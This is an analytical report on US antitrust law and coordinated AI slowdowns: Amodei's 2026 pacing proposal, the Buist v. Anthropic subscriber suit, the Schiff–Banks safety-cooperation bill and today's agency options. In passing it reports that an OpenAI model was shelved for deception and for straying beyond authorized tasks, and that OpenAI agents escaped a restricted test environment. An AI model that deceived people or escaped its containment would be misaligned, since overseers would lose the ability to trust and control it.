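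Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He argued that an extra year or two would be far more useful now. He wanted developers to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had done so, but he wasn't asking anyone to stop training models.

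His plan has three parts:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each developer gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
- **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

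The antitrust problem comes from coordination among developers. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support. He wanted the US government to mediate the companies' discussions "or at least enable" them, Huamani reported. Officials wouldn't have to take part, but they would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations."

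The effect of such a waiver would depend on what it covered. If it protected conversations about test results, developer A's lawyers could approve a warning to developer B more quickly. But limiting the rate of progress requires a commitment from the companies, and a waiver for conversations might not protect a commitment that resulted from them. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismissed the industry's request for an antitrust exemption as "a ruse" and suggested ways to structure safety talks in the meantime.

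### What the rivals replied

The table gives the replies as the plaintiffs describe them in their complaint. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) summarizes the complaint.

| Executive | Reply on 12 September | Specific commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | "Dario is right" | None |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" | OpenAI would take the first step, embedded evaluators |
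| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Called the essay the right path forward | None, though he linked it to an industry standards body he had proposed two months earlier |

Altman also said he would welcome consistent safety rules at the federal level, but he thought developers could start "the work of providing this confidence" without first getting a new law or an exemption from antitrust rules. Two days later, according to the plaintiffs, he said AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be."

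Altman and Amodei didn't necessarily disagree about the law. OpenAI can let evaluators into its offices without agreeing anything with Anthropic, so it needs no exemption for that. A shared limit on progress carries much more antitrust risk. A plaintiff can argue that Altman meant his remarks about not waiting and about going slower to apply to the same plan. Stan reported that the lawsuit includes both Amodei's line about a waiver and Altman's refusal to wait for one.

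### The complaint

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed *Buist v. Anthropic, PBC* in the federal court for the Northern District of California on 18 September. They are from Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, and want to represent a nationwide class of paying subscribers. They are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, and their only claim is that the four companies broke Section 1 by agreeing to slow the improvement of their models.

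The plaintiffs say that Amodei publicly proposed an illegal agreement and that the other three publicly accepted it, beginning with Musk about an hour later.

The plaintiffs also allege that the companies had been preparing for this since the summer. In July, executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs say company representatives have met regularly in a working group since then. They also cite Chris Lehane's 15 September remark about OpenAI's work with Anthropic and Google.

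The evidence against SpaceXAI looks weaker. In Levine's summary, neither the July statement nor Lehane's remark involves the company, so the main evidence left is Musk's three-word post. Musk could fairly say that he was agreeing with an essay rather than with a competitor's production plan.

The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down by itself, and they don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, objects to the companies deciding among themselves how fast to go. He said AI "could kill us all" if powerful companies were left to control safety through self-serving private agreements.

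The subscribers' claimed loss is less obvious than in most antitrust cases, because their monthly prices didn't go up. They argue that a subscription buys access to a company's best models and to future improvements, so if the companies agree to improve their models more slowly, subscribers pay the same price for less. They call the difference a "quality-adjusted overcharge". They want treble damages and a court order ending the alleged agreement.

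By 3 October, the plaintiffs had served all four companies, and none had responded. OpenAI's response was due on 14 October and the others' a day later. The court scheduled the first case conference for 23 December, so as of early December the case is still at an early stage. No court has accepted any of the allegations.

### Following a rival and agreeing with one

To win damages, the subscribers must prove that the companies had an agreement, that it restrained competition unreasonably, and that it cost the subscribers money. They would rely on the decisions against output limits discussed earlier to prove the second point. The companies would probably begin by disputing that they had an agreement.

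The leading case on this is *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), also brought by subscribers. They claimed that the big regional telephone companies must have conspired, because the companies had stayed out of one another's territories and had resisted new competitors in similar ways. But the subscribers pointed to no particular meeting or promise, and each company had good reasons of its own to behave as it did. The Supreme Court dismissed the case, holding that a complaint needs enough facts to make an agreement plausible, and that similar behavior plus a bare claim of conspiracy does not meet that standard.

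At this stage, a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they plausibly suggest an agreement. If they do, the plaintiffs can usually demand internal documents and question executives under oath. For a developer, that could be worse than the damages, because the plaintiffs might obtain minutes of the working group, drafts of Amodei's essay, and perhaps any warning one company sent another about a dangerous model.

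Unlike the telephone customers, the AI subscribers can point to a written proposal followed by public replies from the people who run the competing companies. The Supreme Court's decision in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) shows how damaging such evidence can be. The manager of a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, asking them to impose conditions on cinemas that showed films later and more cheaply. Each letter listed all eight recipients, so every distributor knew that its competitors had received the same request. The government had no direct proof that the distributors had agreed with one another, but the Court found a conspiracy because they had known that the plan called for joint action and had gone along with it.

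Amodei's essay also reached every competitor at once and called for joint action. The important difference is that the film distributors then put the cinema manager's conditions into their contracts, so the Court could see that they had carried out a particular plan. Amodei's summary of his plan doesn't specify a rate of progress, a date or a model. If Altman had secretly decided to go faster on 13 September, it's hard to say which term he would have broken.

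A remark can also be an opinion about what the industry should do. "Dario is right" might mean "I promise to slow down if you do," or equally "he has made a good argument." Executives often say their industry is growing too fast or charging too little, and courts don't treat every such remark as a contract. The plaintiffs therefore need evidence that the companies expected one another to act on what they had said.

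Two cases about U.S. airlines had different outcomes. In one, passengers accused four airlines of jointly limiting the number of seats they offered, based partly on executives' repeated public praise of "capacity discipline". A judge let the case proceed in 2016, and American later settled for $45 million and Southwest for $15 million.

The other case, about baggage fees, shows that public remarks can get plaintiffs past the first stage but may not be enough to win. In 2008, AirTran's chief executive told investors that the airline had held off charging for a first checked bag because Delta, its main competitor in Atlanta, didn't charge for one. He said AirTran would rather follow than lead. Delta soon introduced a fee, and AirTran followed a week later. The passengers' case survived the first attempt to dismiss it, but a judge ruled for the airlines in 2017, after both sides had gathered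 their evidence.

The telephone customers had quoted an executive who said that entering another company's territory might be profitable but wouldn't be right. The Supreme Court looked at the rest of what he had told reporters, which included ordinary business reasons for staying out. A judge in the AI case could likewise read all of Amodei's essay, including the passages saying that coordination will need the government's support. Those passages help Anthropic, because a person who says he needs permission to make an agreement has probably not made it yet. The plaintiffs can reply that Amodei knew the agreement was legally doubtful and that Altman then offered to start without permission.

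Other parts of the essay look no better in context. The plaintiffs quote Amodei's remark that a coordinated strategy would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In the full sentence he also wants to preserve the United States' lead in AI, but a plan under which no developer loses customers by slowing down still worries antitrust lawyers.

Altman's earlier remarks may help OpenAI. After the Hugging Face break-in, he said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adjust, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He said this more than six weeks before Amodei's essay, which suggests that he had reached a similar view for his own reasons. The plaintiffs would say the remarks show that the plan was already forming.

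On the facts reported so far, the subscribers have a reasonable chance of persuading a judge that an agreement is plausible, at least among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Proving one would be much harder unless the working group's records contain clearer evidence than the public posts.

### Asking the government together

Under the Noerr–Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases, competing companies may jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would hurt their rivals or customers. In *Noerr* (1961), railroads had run a publicity campaign for laws that would hold back the trucking industry. The Court held that the Sherman Act doesn't forbid such campaigns, even if the aim is to damage a competitor. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the Court extended this protection to requests to executive officials.

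The July statement fits this protection well. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI deliberately, and they asked nothing of one another. The statement has more than 1,100 signatures, including those of Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. The plaintiffs probably couldn't win damages for the statement itself, but the Supreme Court noted in *Pennington* that a judge may still admit a protected petition as evidence of the companies' purpose.

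In his essay, Amodei petitions the government for a waiver and proposes to his competitors that developers coordinate limits on progress. The protection for petitioning doesn't extend to that proposal just because both appear in the same essay.

Developers also can't protect a private slowdown by saying that it is meant to produce a law. In the 1980s, a group of lawyers in Washington, D.C., whom the city paid to defend poor people, refused new cases until the city raised their pay. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court said that the lawyers had been free to lobby for higher pay, but that their joint refusal to work was illegal per se. A and B could therefore jointly ask Congress for a mandatory pause, but they could not safely agree to withhold their models until Congress passed one.

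The protection may not cover private standards bodies like the one Hassabis proposed. The steel companies that kept plastic conduit out of a fire-safety code argued that they were in effect petitioning governments, because many states and cities adopted the code as law. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), partly because the private association's decision itself caused some of the damage to a plastic-conduit company. Developers who want the protection would be safest making their request directly to Congress or an agency.

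### Small losses for many subscribers

No one has published a reliable estimate of what the alleged agreement cost. An invented calculation shows how the damages could grow. Suppose 10 million people pay $20 a month, and a slowdown takes away 10 percent of what their subscriptions are worth for three months:

10,000,000 × $20 × 10% × 3 = $60 million

Treble damages would then be $180 million. Each subscriber would have lost only $6, so a lawsuit like this makes sense only as a class action.

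The damages depend almost entirely on how much the slowdown reduced the value and how long the loss lasted, and nobody knows either number. If the slowdown reduced the value by 1 percent instead of 10, the damages would be $18 million after trebling. If the loss stayed at 10 percent but lasted a year, they would be $720 million.

Each company that joined an illegal agreement is liable for everyone's losses, including those of its competitors' customers, and has no right under federal antitrust law to make the other companies contribute. SpaceXAI could in principle owe money to people who had only subscribed to ChatGPT. This gives the smaller defendants a strong reason to settle early, even if they think they would probably win.

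The 10 percent figure would be very hard to prove. The plaintiffs' economist would have to describe the models that the companies would have released without an agreement, when they would have released them, and how much more a subscriber would have valued them. Losses may also vary between subscribers, since someone who uses Claude for recipes may have lost nothing from a six-week delay, while a programmer may have lost a lot. To represent both, the plaintiffs would have to persuade the judge that they can show losses across the class with mostly the same evidence.

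Timing is another weakness. The plaintiffs say the companies formed the agreement in September 2026, but admit that any effect had not yet reached the models subscribers could use, because development takes months. They argue that the agreement had already changed the companies' plans for investment and releases. That might be enough for an injunction, since the law allows one against a threatened loss, but damages require an actual loss.

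### Delays announced separately

Since the lawsuit began, OpenAI and Anthropic have both announced delays that they describe as their own decisions. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported on 28 September that OpenAI had canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

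At the end of November, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), saying that the time would go to improving security and alignment and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic is also holding back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

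Amodei called Anthropic's actions "voluntary and unilateral". In September, he had wanted companies to coordinate limits on progress, but in November he recalled that step as a proposal for democratic governments and industry to "work together to govern the pace of AI". The lawsuit may have influenced this change in how he described the plan. He also outlined a law that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

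An announcement's risks depend on whether the company makes its plans conditional on its competitors' plans. The table compares four announcements, starting with Anthropic's earlier statement about a pause.

| Announcement | Stated reason | Conditional on rivals? | Risk that it looks like part of an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic would expect to slow or pause if others verifiably did (June) | AI may soon build its own successors | Yes | Fairly high |
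| OpenAI pauses training again (September) | A model escaped a restricted environment | No | Low |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | The model did badly in alignment tests | No | Low |
| Anthropic delays training until January (November) | More time for security and alignment | No | Low to moderate |

The June statement is the closest of the four to an offer, and a piece in Lawfare described it as readiness to halt work on Anthropic's most lucrative products. The FTC can act against an offer of this kind even if no competitor accepts it. In 2006, for example, it settled with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper inserts. The FTC said Valassis had used a call with investors to propose ending a price war with its only major competitor. Subscribers can't sue under the law the FTC used, but they could present the June statement as background to what happened in September.

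OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is much easier to defend. A company that finds deception in its own product has an obvious reason to withhold the product, whatever its competitors are doing. OpenAI presumably also has records of the tests from before the decision. If a court believed those records, the plaintiffs would have trouble showing that Amodei's essay influenced the decision.

Anthropic's position is harder to defend because no failed test or accident prompted the training delay, and Amodei announced it as a step toward rules he wants the whole industry to follow. A plaintiff could say that Anthropic was carrying out its side of the September agreement and showing the others that it had. Anthropic's best answer is that it acted before its competitors did. In a slowdown agreement, a company gives up some speed in return for its competitors doing the same, but Anthropic gave up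 at least six weeks without any publicly known promise of that kind.

Announcing a delay could also help the plaintiffs, who in September couldn't point to any product that had arrived late. They could now try to add GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's next model to their complaint. They would still have to connect each delay to an agreement, but a late model is a more concrete loss than a change in investment incentives.

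Companies have legitimate reasons to announce delays rather than stay silent. Customers need to know when a product is coming, and a company selling shares to the public has to tell investors about important changes to its plans. These reasons make an announcement look less like a message to competitors. The antitrust risk grows when a company adds details that only a competitor would need, such as how long it is willing to wait for others to join in.

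Developer A can therefore publish its test result and say it is holding back its model until the model passes, as long as it asks nothing of B. B's lawyers would want B to run the test itself and write down its own reasons before announcing a delay, especially if B's announcement came within days of A's. But B would know that A was holding back its model, because B could read the same announcement as A's customers.

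## The bill in Congress to protect safety cooperation

When Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver in September 2026, Congress already had a bill that would go further. The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would let competing developers warn one another about dangerous AI, and agree to delay it, without breaking antitrust law. Senators Adam Schiff (D-California) and Jim Banks (R-Indiana) introduced it on 23 July. Representatives Bob Latta (R-Ohio) and George Whitesides (D-California) introduced a companion bill in the House.

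### Six risks and two protections

The U.S. Senate's text of the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* covers six risks:

- theft, distillation, weaponization or development of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran in a way that significantly threatens national security
- substantial help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon
- disruption or loss of control of critical infrastructure that would probably have a significant effect on security or public health
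- a substantial loss of people's ability to monitor, control or shut down an AI system
- AI that improves AI autonomously and so creates a substantial risk of any of the harms above
- vulnerability to unauthorized access that creates a substantial risk of any of those harms or benefits one of the four countries

Companies could respond to these risks in two ways, under different conditions.

| | Sharing information or help | Delaying or limiting AI together |
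|---|---|---|
| What companies may do | Exchange information, software, hardware, data or staff | Agree to delay or limit the release, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI |
| Notice | None | Written notice to the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division before the delay starts |
| What they must prove if sued | Good faith and an exclusive safety purpose | The same |
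| Conduct the bill expressly excludes | Price fixing, dividing markets, monopolizing, boycotts, and exchanging price or cost information | None |

A company meets the "exclusive" test if "not more than an insubstantial part" of what it does serves another purpose. The bill doesn't define "insubstantial", so judges would have to decide how much commercial benefit is too much.

*Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), an announcement from Banks's office, says that the bill "explicitly prohibits" price fixing, boycotts and similar conduct. In the bill's text, those prohibitions limit only the sharing of information and help, not agreements to delay AI. This hardly matters for price fixing, which is not a way of delaying AI, but it matters more for boycotts, because the delay clause doesn't require the AI to be the companies' own. Three cloud providers could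 agree to deny a startup the computing power to train a model they consider dangerous, and claim protection for limiting its "training". They would have to prove that they weren't trying to get rid of a competitor, but the startup might go out of business before a court decided. Congress could prevent this by limiting the clause to delays of a company's own models.

### Developer A sends its test result

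The bill covers AI's potential to cause harm, including during testing, so A's result could qualify even though its model has hurt no one. A would have to show that a model able to break into well-defended networks could substantially help someone develop or use an offensive cyber weapon, which a judge would probably accept.

A could then send B the result and the test instructions on the day it confirmed the result, without telling the government. It could also lend B an engineer or some computing time to run the test. B would have to use this help for a security purpose and have reasonable internal controls against other uses. If B's researchers used A's description to build a stronger model, B would lose its protection but A would not, because this condition applies only to the recipient.

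The bill would change less for warnings than its supporters suggest, because a bare warning already carries little antitrust risk. Its main benefit would be faster legal review. Just Security points out that antitrust analysis can depend heavily on the facts of each case, and that slow reviews can deter busy researchers from asking for permission at all. With a statute to rely on, A's lawyers could approve most warnings by checking them against a short list.

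A's lawyers would still be wise to delete the sentence in its draft that said A would hold its model until March. The bill excludes exchanges of prices and costs from protection but doesn't mention release dates. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, whose wording the bill often follows, also excludes customer lists and "information regarding future competitive planning". The bill has a good reason not to exclude customer lists, since developers that compare suspicious accounts to detect distillation would be exchanging something similar. It is harder to see why a warning needs a release date. If A included one and B then waited until March too, a plaintiff could argue that they had agreed on a delay without giving notice.

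### A and B agree to wait

Suppose A and B agree to hold back both models until 31 March while they build safeguards. Before the delay starts, they must send the Justice Department a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. The bill doesn't require them to attach evidence.

A and B wouldn't need the department's approval, or even a reply, before starting the delay. The bill also sets no waiting period, so they could send the notice on Monday morning and start that afternoon. Companies planning a large merger, by comparison, usually have to wait 30 days after notifying the government. Starting right away suits an emergency like this one, with B's release only weeks away. But A and B would be holding back valuable products without knowing whether the law protected them.

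They might find out only when a customer sued. The exemption is an affirmative defense, so A and B would have to raise it and prove that it was more likely than not that they had acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce a covered risk. Judges usually decide such questions after the two sides have exchanged evidence, so A and B would still have to open their files to the customer's lawyers.

B's motives could put the exemption at risk for both companies. Suppose B's model was already six weeks behind schedule for ordinary technical reasons, and one of its managers wrote that the agreement would stop A from taking B's customers in the meantime. The customer suing them would argue that B had joined for commercial reasons. The bill requires each company to prove its own motives, so A might still be protected. But it also requires that the companies coordinate exclusively to reduce risk,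 and a judge could decide that an agreement with B did not qualify. A's protection might then depend on B's internal emails, which A's lawyers had never seen. If the exemption failed and the customer won, the companies would again face treble damages.

The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop the delay. The companies would lose their protection in that case if they failed to prove their good faith and exclusive purpose, or if the government showed that the delay was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. The government could argue that a less careful developer would win A's and B's customers, or that Chinese developers would use the time to catch up. An administration that cared mainly about staying ahead of China could make the second argument against almost any pause, though it would have to convince a judge.

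The bill doesn't limit how long a delay can last. If A and B extended theirs to September, the original notice would no longer be accurate. They would presumably need to send another, but the text doesn't require one.

Allowing companies to limit "testing" and "evaluation" together makes some sense, although it also looks odd in a safety bill. After OpenAI's agents escaped during a security test, developers might want to suspend a dangerous kind of test until they have better isolation controls. But an agreement to put less effort into finding dangers should fail the purpose requirement.

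A joint delay could also give the government more time with new models. Just Security suggests that several developers might want to offer more than the 30 days in Trump's June order, but worry about falling behind if they do so alone. Under the bill, they could all agree to offer 90 days.

### Could the notice reach CAISI?

If the Justice Department received a notice about A and B's delay, it would learn of a danger that CAISI might not know about. The bill lets the department use the notice only for the injunction provision and requires it to withhold the notice from public records requests. The same limits apply to any information derived from the notice that would reveal its substance.

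CAISI could arguably see the notice, but only to advise the Justice Department on whether to seek an injunction. The department has to understand the risk to persuade a court that a delay increases it, and antitrust lawyers can't test a model themselves. CAISI could not use what it learned to test other developers' models or warn hospitals. The government might therefore have a written description of a model that breaks into well-defended networks but no clear authority to tell the people who defend them.

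The restriction has a sensible purpose, because developers will describe a danger more frankly if they don't expect the description to be used against them. After the Commerce Department forced Fable off the market, A would want to know that its notice could not lead to export controls. A can still send its test result to CAISI directly, since the restriction covers only what the Justice Department receives. The bill would be better if it let the Justice Department pass the description of the danger to CAISI for testing and warnings, and still forbade other uses.

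Secrecy also makes abuse harder to catch. When companies register a joint research venture under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, the government publishes a short notice that names them and describes the research in general terms. The bill requires no such notice, so A's and B's customers might never learn of the agreement that delayed the companies' models, and could hardly sue over it. A notice could name the companies and state the length of the delay without describing the attack.

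### State antitrust law

A federal exemption would be much less useful if states could punish the same conduct. The bill uses the definition of antitrust laws in the 2015 cybersecurity law, which includes a state's antitrust law only to the extent that it is consistent with federal law. The bill adds that such laws "are consistent to the extent they do not conflict".

That should cover most state claims. If a subscriber sued A and B under a state law that worked like Section 1, the companies could use the exemption.

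The more clearly a stricter state law conflicts with federal law, the more easily a plaintiff could argue that it falls outside the bill's definition, and so outside the exemption. A and B would then have to argue that the federal statute overrides the state law. They might well win, because Congress would have decided to permit the delay, but they would be relying on a general legal principle rather than the bill's wording. A sentence forbidding states to penalize conduct that the bill permits would remove the uncertainty.

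The exemption also covers only antitrust law. It would not protect a developer from claims like California's against OpenAI, which concern public nuisance and deception. It also would not bind European competition authorities if A and B delayed their models worldwide.

### The 2015 cybersecurity law

In the early 2010s, some companies were reluctant to tell competitors about cyberattacks because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. The Justice Department and the FTC issued a reassuring statement in 2014, but it could not protect companies from private plaintiffs or state claims. Congress provided that protection in December 2015 by passing a law that lets companies exchange certain information about cyber threats, and help one another deal with them, without violating antitrust law.

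It is hard to say how much more companies shared as a result. Just Security concludes that the law may not have changed much about what companies could legally do, but made it much clearer and more certain. That is plausible, though the article gives no figures.

Businesses that use the law want to keep it. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that banks, utilities and other industries were asking Congress to extend its liability protections through 2035. *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reported that experts consulted by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, also wanted a long-term renewal. This support suggests that the law is useful, but it doesn't show how much the antitrust exemption contributes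 compared with the law's other protections.

The 2015 law is a good precedent for letting one developer send another a warning. Its antitrust exemption covers information and assistance but not agreements to hold back products, so it is a poor precedent for letting developers delay their models together.

The cyber information-sharing law also shows how unreliable a temporary protection can be, since it has lapsed twice. In September 2026, Congress extended it only to 11 December, through a stopgap spending measure (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech.

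The AI bill borrows two of its definitions from the 2015 law, so if that law lapsed again, it would be unclear whether they still applied. Courts would probably still apply them, but Congress could avoid the question by writing the definitions out in full in the bill.

### Three drafts and the defense bill

The sponsors first tried to attach the exemption to the annual defense authorization bill, which attracts many unrelated proposals because Congress almost always passes it. Latta drafted the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) in June. Schiff and Banks submitted a similar amendment to the Senate's defense bill, and the Congressional Record printed the amendment on 13 July. They introduced the separate bill ten days later.

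| | House amendment, June | Senate amendment, 13 July | Separate bill, 23 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies may do about a delay | Exchange information and help to coordinate strategies | The same | Coordinate and "enter into agreements" |
| Who receives the notice | The Attorney General and the FTC | The Attorney General | The head of the Antitrust Division |
| When AI that improves itself counts as a risk | When it creates a "reasonable risk" of certain other harms | The same | When it creates a "substantial risk" of them |

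The separate bill's most important change is its wording on agreements, which clearly covers a signed promise between A and B to delay. Under either amendment, A and B could have discussed a delay, but a plaintiff could have argued that a signed promise went beyond exchanging information.

The bill also protects companies better from the government. Under the June amendment, companies would have lost their immunity if the Attorney General or the FTC found that they were acting in bad faith or were "otherwise unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". A new FTC chair who disliked an existing pause could have made such a finding, and private plaintiffs could then have tried to use it. Under the bill, a court decides the question.

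Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported on 17 September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defense legislation earlier in the year. It was then dropped during negotiations. The drafts changed so much in five weeks that disagreement about the exemption's breadth is a plausible reason, but the drafts alone don't establish it.

The defense bill was still unfinished in the autumn. Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, compared the version the full House had passed with the one the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved. On 17 November, Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, was still urging Congress to pass the bill without provisions he thought would harm the AI chip industry. Supporters of the 2015 law want its ten-year renewal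 included in the same bill, as Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, so the AI exemption would have to compete with that renewal for space and attention.

The separate bill has made little visible progress. PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026) lists the Senate version as referred to the Judiciary Committee. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists Banks as its only co-sponsor when Schiff introduced it, and five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors for the House version. By early December, there was no public sign of a vote on either version. If the bill hasn't become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

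### Supporters and opponents

The sponsors mainly present the bill as a defense against China. According to a one-page summary from Sen. Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), Anthropic caught Chinese developers using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Banks said American companies "must be able to collaboratively defend against our adversaries".

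This argument has won support from groups that often disagree about AI. Sen. Banks's office lists endorsements from Google, the conservative Heritage Foundation, and organizations concerned with catastrophic risks, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Health-ISAC, which hospitals and other health organizations use to share warnings about cyberattacks, says the bill would also help protect patients. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group, argues that companies that can coordinate without legal risk "lose the excuse for staying silent". That may be the best argument for the sharing clause, because if A still didn't warn B once the law clearly protected warnings, officials would know that antitrust fears weren't the reason.

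The announcement says very little about joint delays. It mentions "defensive measures", but its list of key provisions doesn't say that companies could agree to hold back a model or stop training one. The Just Security article, written by people who advised the sponsors, is more open about this. It defends joint delays as a way to relieve the pressure to release quickly, and considers abuse highly unlikely under the bill's conditions. The burden of proof is a serious obstacle to abuse, but a secret notice with no time limit makes it harder for outsiders to check the companies' claims.

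After Amodei's essay, the public argument shifted to slowing down. *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'* (Mark, 2026), a post on a small investment blog, reports that on 15 September two Senate Republicans criticized antitrust exemptions for AI companies' safety discussions. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out. Law360 describes that request as a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, so the criticism doesn't apply equally to every part of the bill. It has little force against A's warning to B, but much more against an agreement among the largest developers to stop training, especially if they could also restrict someone else's models.

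That week, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wanted congressional leaders to hold a vote on a different AI bill, which was their own (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Senators who want binding rules have a tactical reason to resist an exemption, whatever they think of its wording. Developers want legal protection, so Congress would lose some bargaining power if it granted that protection before they accepted any duties in return. A company that could agree with its rivals on how fast to develop AI might also lobby less for a regulator.

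Congress could separate the two parts of the bill. The protection for warnings closely resembles an existing law, and few of the objections apply to it. The protection for delays still needs at least a time limit, a public summary of each notice and a role for CAISI. The first part would have a better chance of passing by itself, but B would then have to decide alone whether to delay. The bill would also lack protection for joint limits on early access to new models, which the Just Security article calls for.

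Even that chance may be modest. Banks and utilities support the 2015 law, and Congress would only have to extend it, yet its long-term renewal has been stalled for more than a year.

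## Whether antitrust agencies would protect a coordinated pause

The Schiff–Banks bill would protect a joint delay by statute. Until Congress passes something like it, developers A and B can only ask for reassurance from the two federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department's Antitrust Division and the FTC, or rely on two older statutes that protect some joint work.

### What A and B could use today

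| Tool | What it protects against | How long it takes | Could it cover a joint pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidelines | Nothing formally, but they show what the agencies are likely to challenge | Months or years to write, then no wait | No general guidelines on collaboration have been in force since December 2024 |
| Business review letter | In practice, a Justice Department case | Usually months, but about a week in the 2020 emergency | Perhaps a narrow one |
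| FTC advisory opinion | An FTC case, if the commissioners themselves issue the opinion | Usually months | Perhaps a narrow one |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | The per se rule and treble damages | No wait, but the companies must notify the agencies within 90 days of signing | Mostly not |
| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | Federal and state antitrust claims, including private ones | About three months in 2020 | Possibly, if the government sponsors it |

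Miller writes that developers' existing avenues for safety work provide different degrees of protection and oversight. That is true of these five, and the ones that provide the most protection also require the most government involvement.

The agencies explain in guidelines how they read the law. With good guidelines, A's lawyers could approve a routine exchange in an afternoon. But neither the agencies nor the courts have to follow them.

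In a business review letter, the Justice Department states whether it intends to challenge conduct that a company proposes. A and B would describe their plan in writing before starting it. The Antitrust Division could then question their customers and competitors before replying that it did not currently intend to sue, that it might sue, or that it declined to answer. It can change its position later. According to its rules, however, it has never brought a criminal case over conduct that the companies had fully and truthfully disclosed in their request. That matters a lot to executives, because violating Section 1 is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison.

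For some requests, the division has aimed to answer within 60 to 90 days of receiving all the information it needs. B plans to release its model in six weeks, so the answer might come too late. The request and the answer also normally become public, so A would have to put details of the attack in a confidential attachment.

The FTC's advisory opinions work similarly. If the commissioners issue one, the FTC can't act against a company for relying on it in good faith unless it withdraws the opinion and the company carries on anyway. An opinion from FTC staff gives less protection. The FTC normally turns down questions it could answer only after extensive investigation or testing, and whether a model is dangerous enough to justify a pause may be one of them. A's lawyers might also hesitate to send more documents to an agency that is already investigating Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety practices.

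Unlike a letter, the research act also applies to state claims that resemble federal ones, guaranteeing the rule of reason and limiting damages. But it excludes most restrictions on marketing and most agreements that restrict what members research outside the venture. A and B could run a joint laboratory under the act to study network attacks, but the act would not cover a promise to stop training their own models. The act also covers standards bodies but not the companies that take part in them, so a body that published a safety test could be protected while B, which had promised to follow the test, was not.

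The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950, offers the broadest protection. It lets the government invite competitors to make a voluntary agreement when conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense, which the act defines to include protecting critical infrastructure. A model that can break into hospitals and power companies could qualify as such a threat. An official must chair the companies' meetings, and the Attorney General must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the purpose. Companies that follow the agreement have a defense against federal and state antitrust claims, whoever brings them. The part of the act on voluntary agreements does not need periodic renewal, unlike most of the act.

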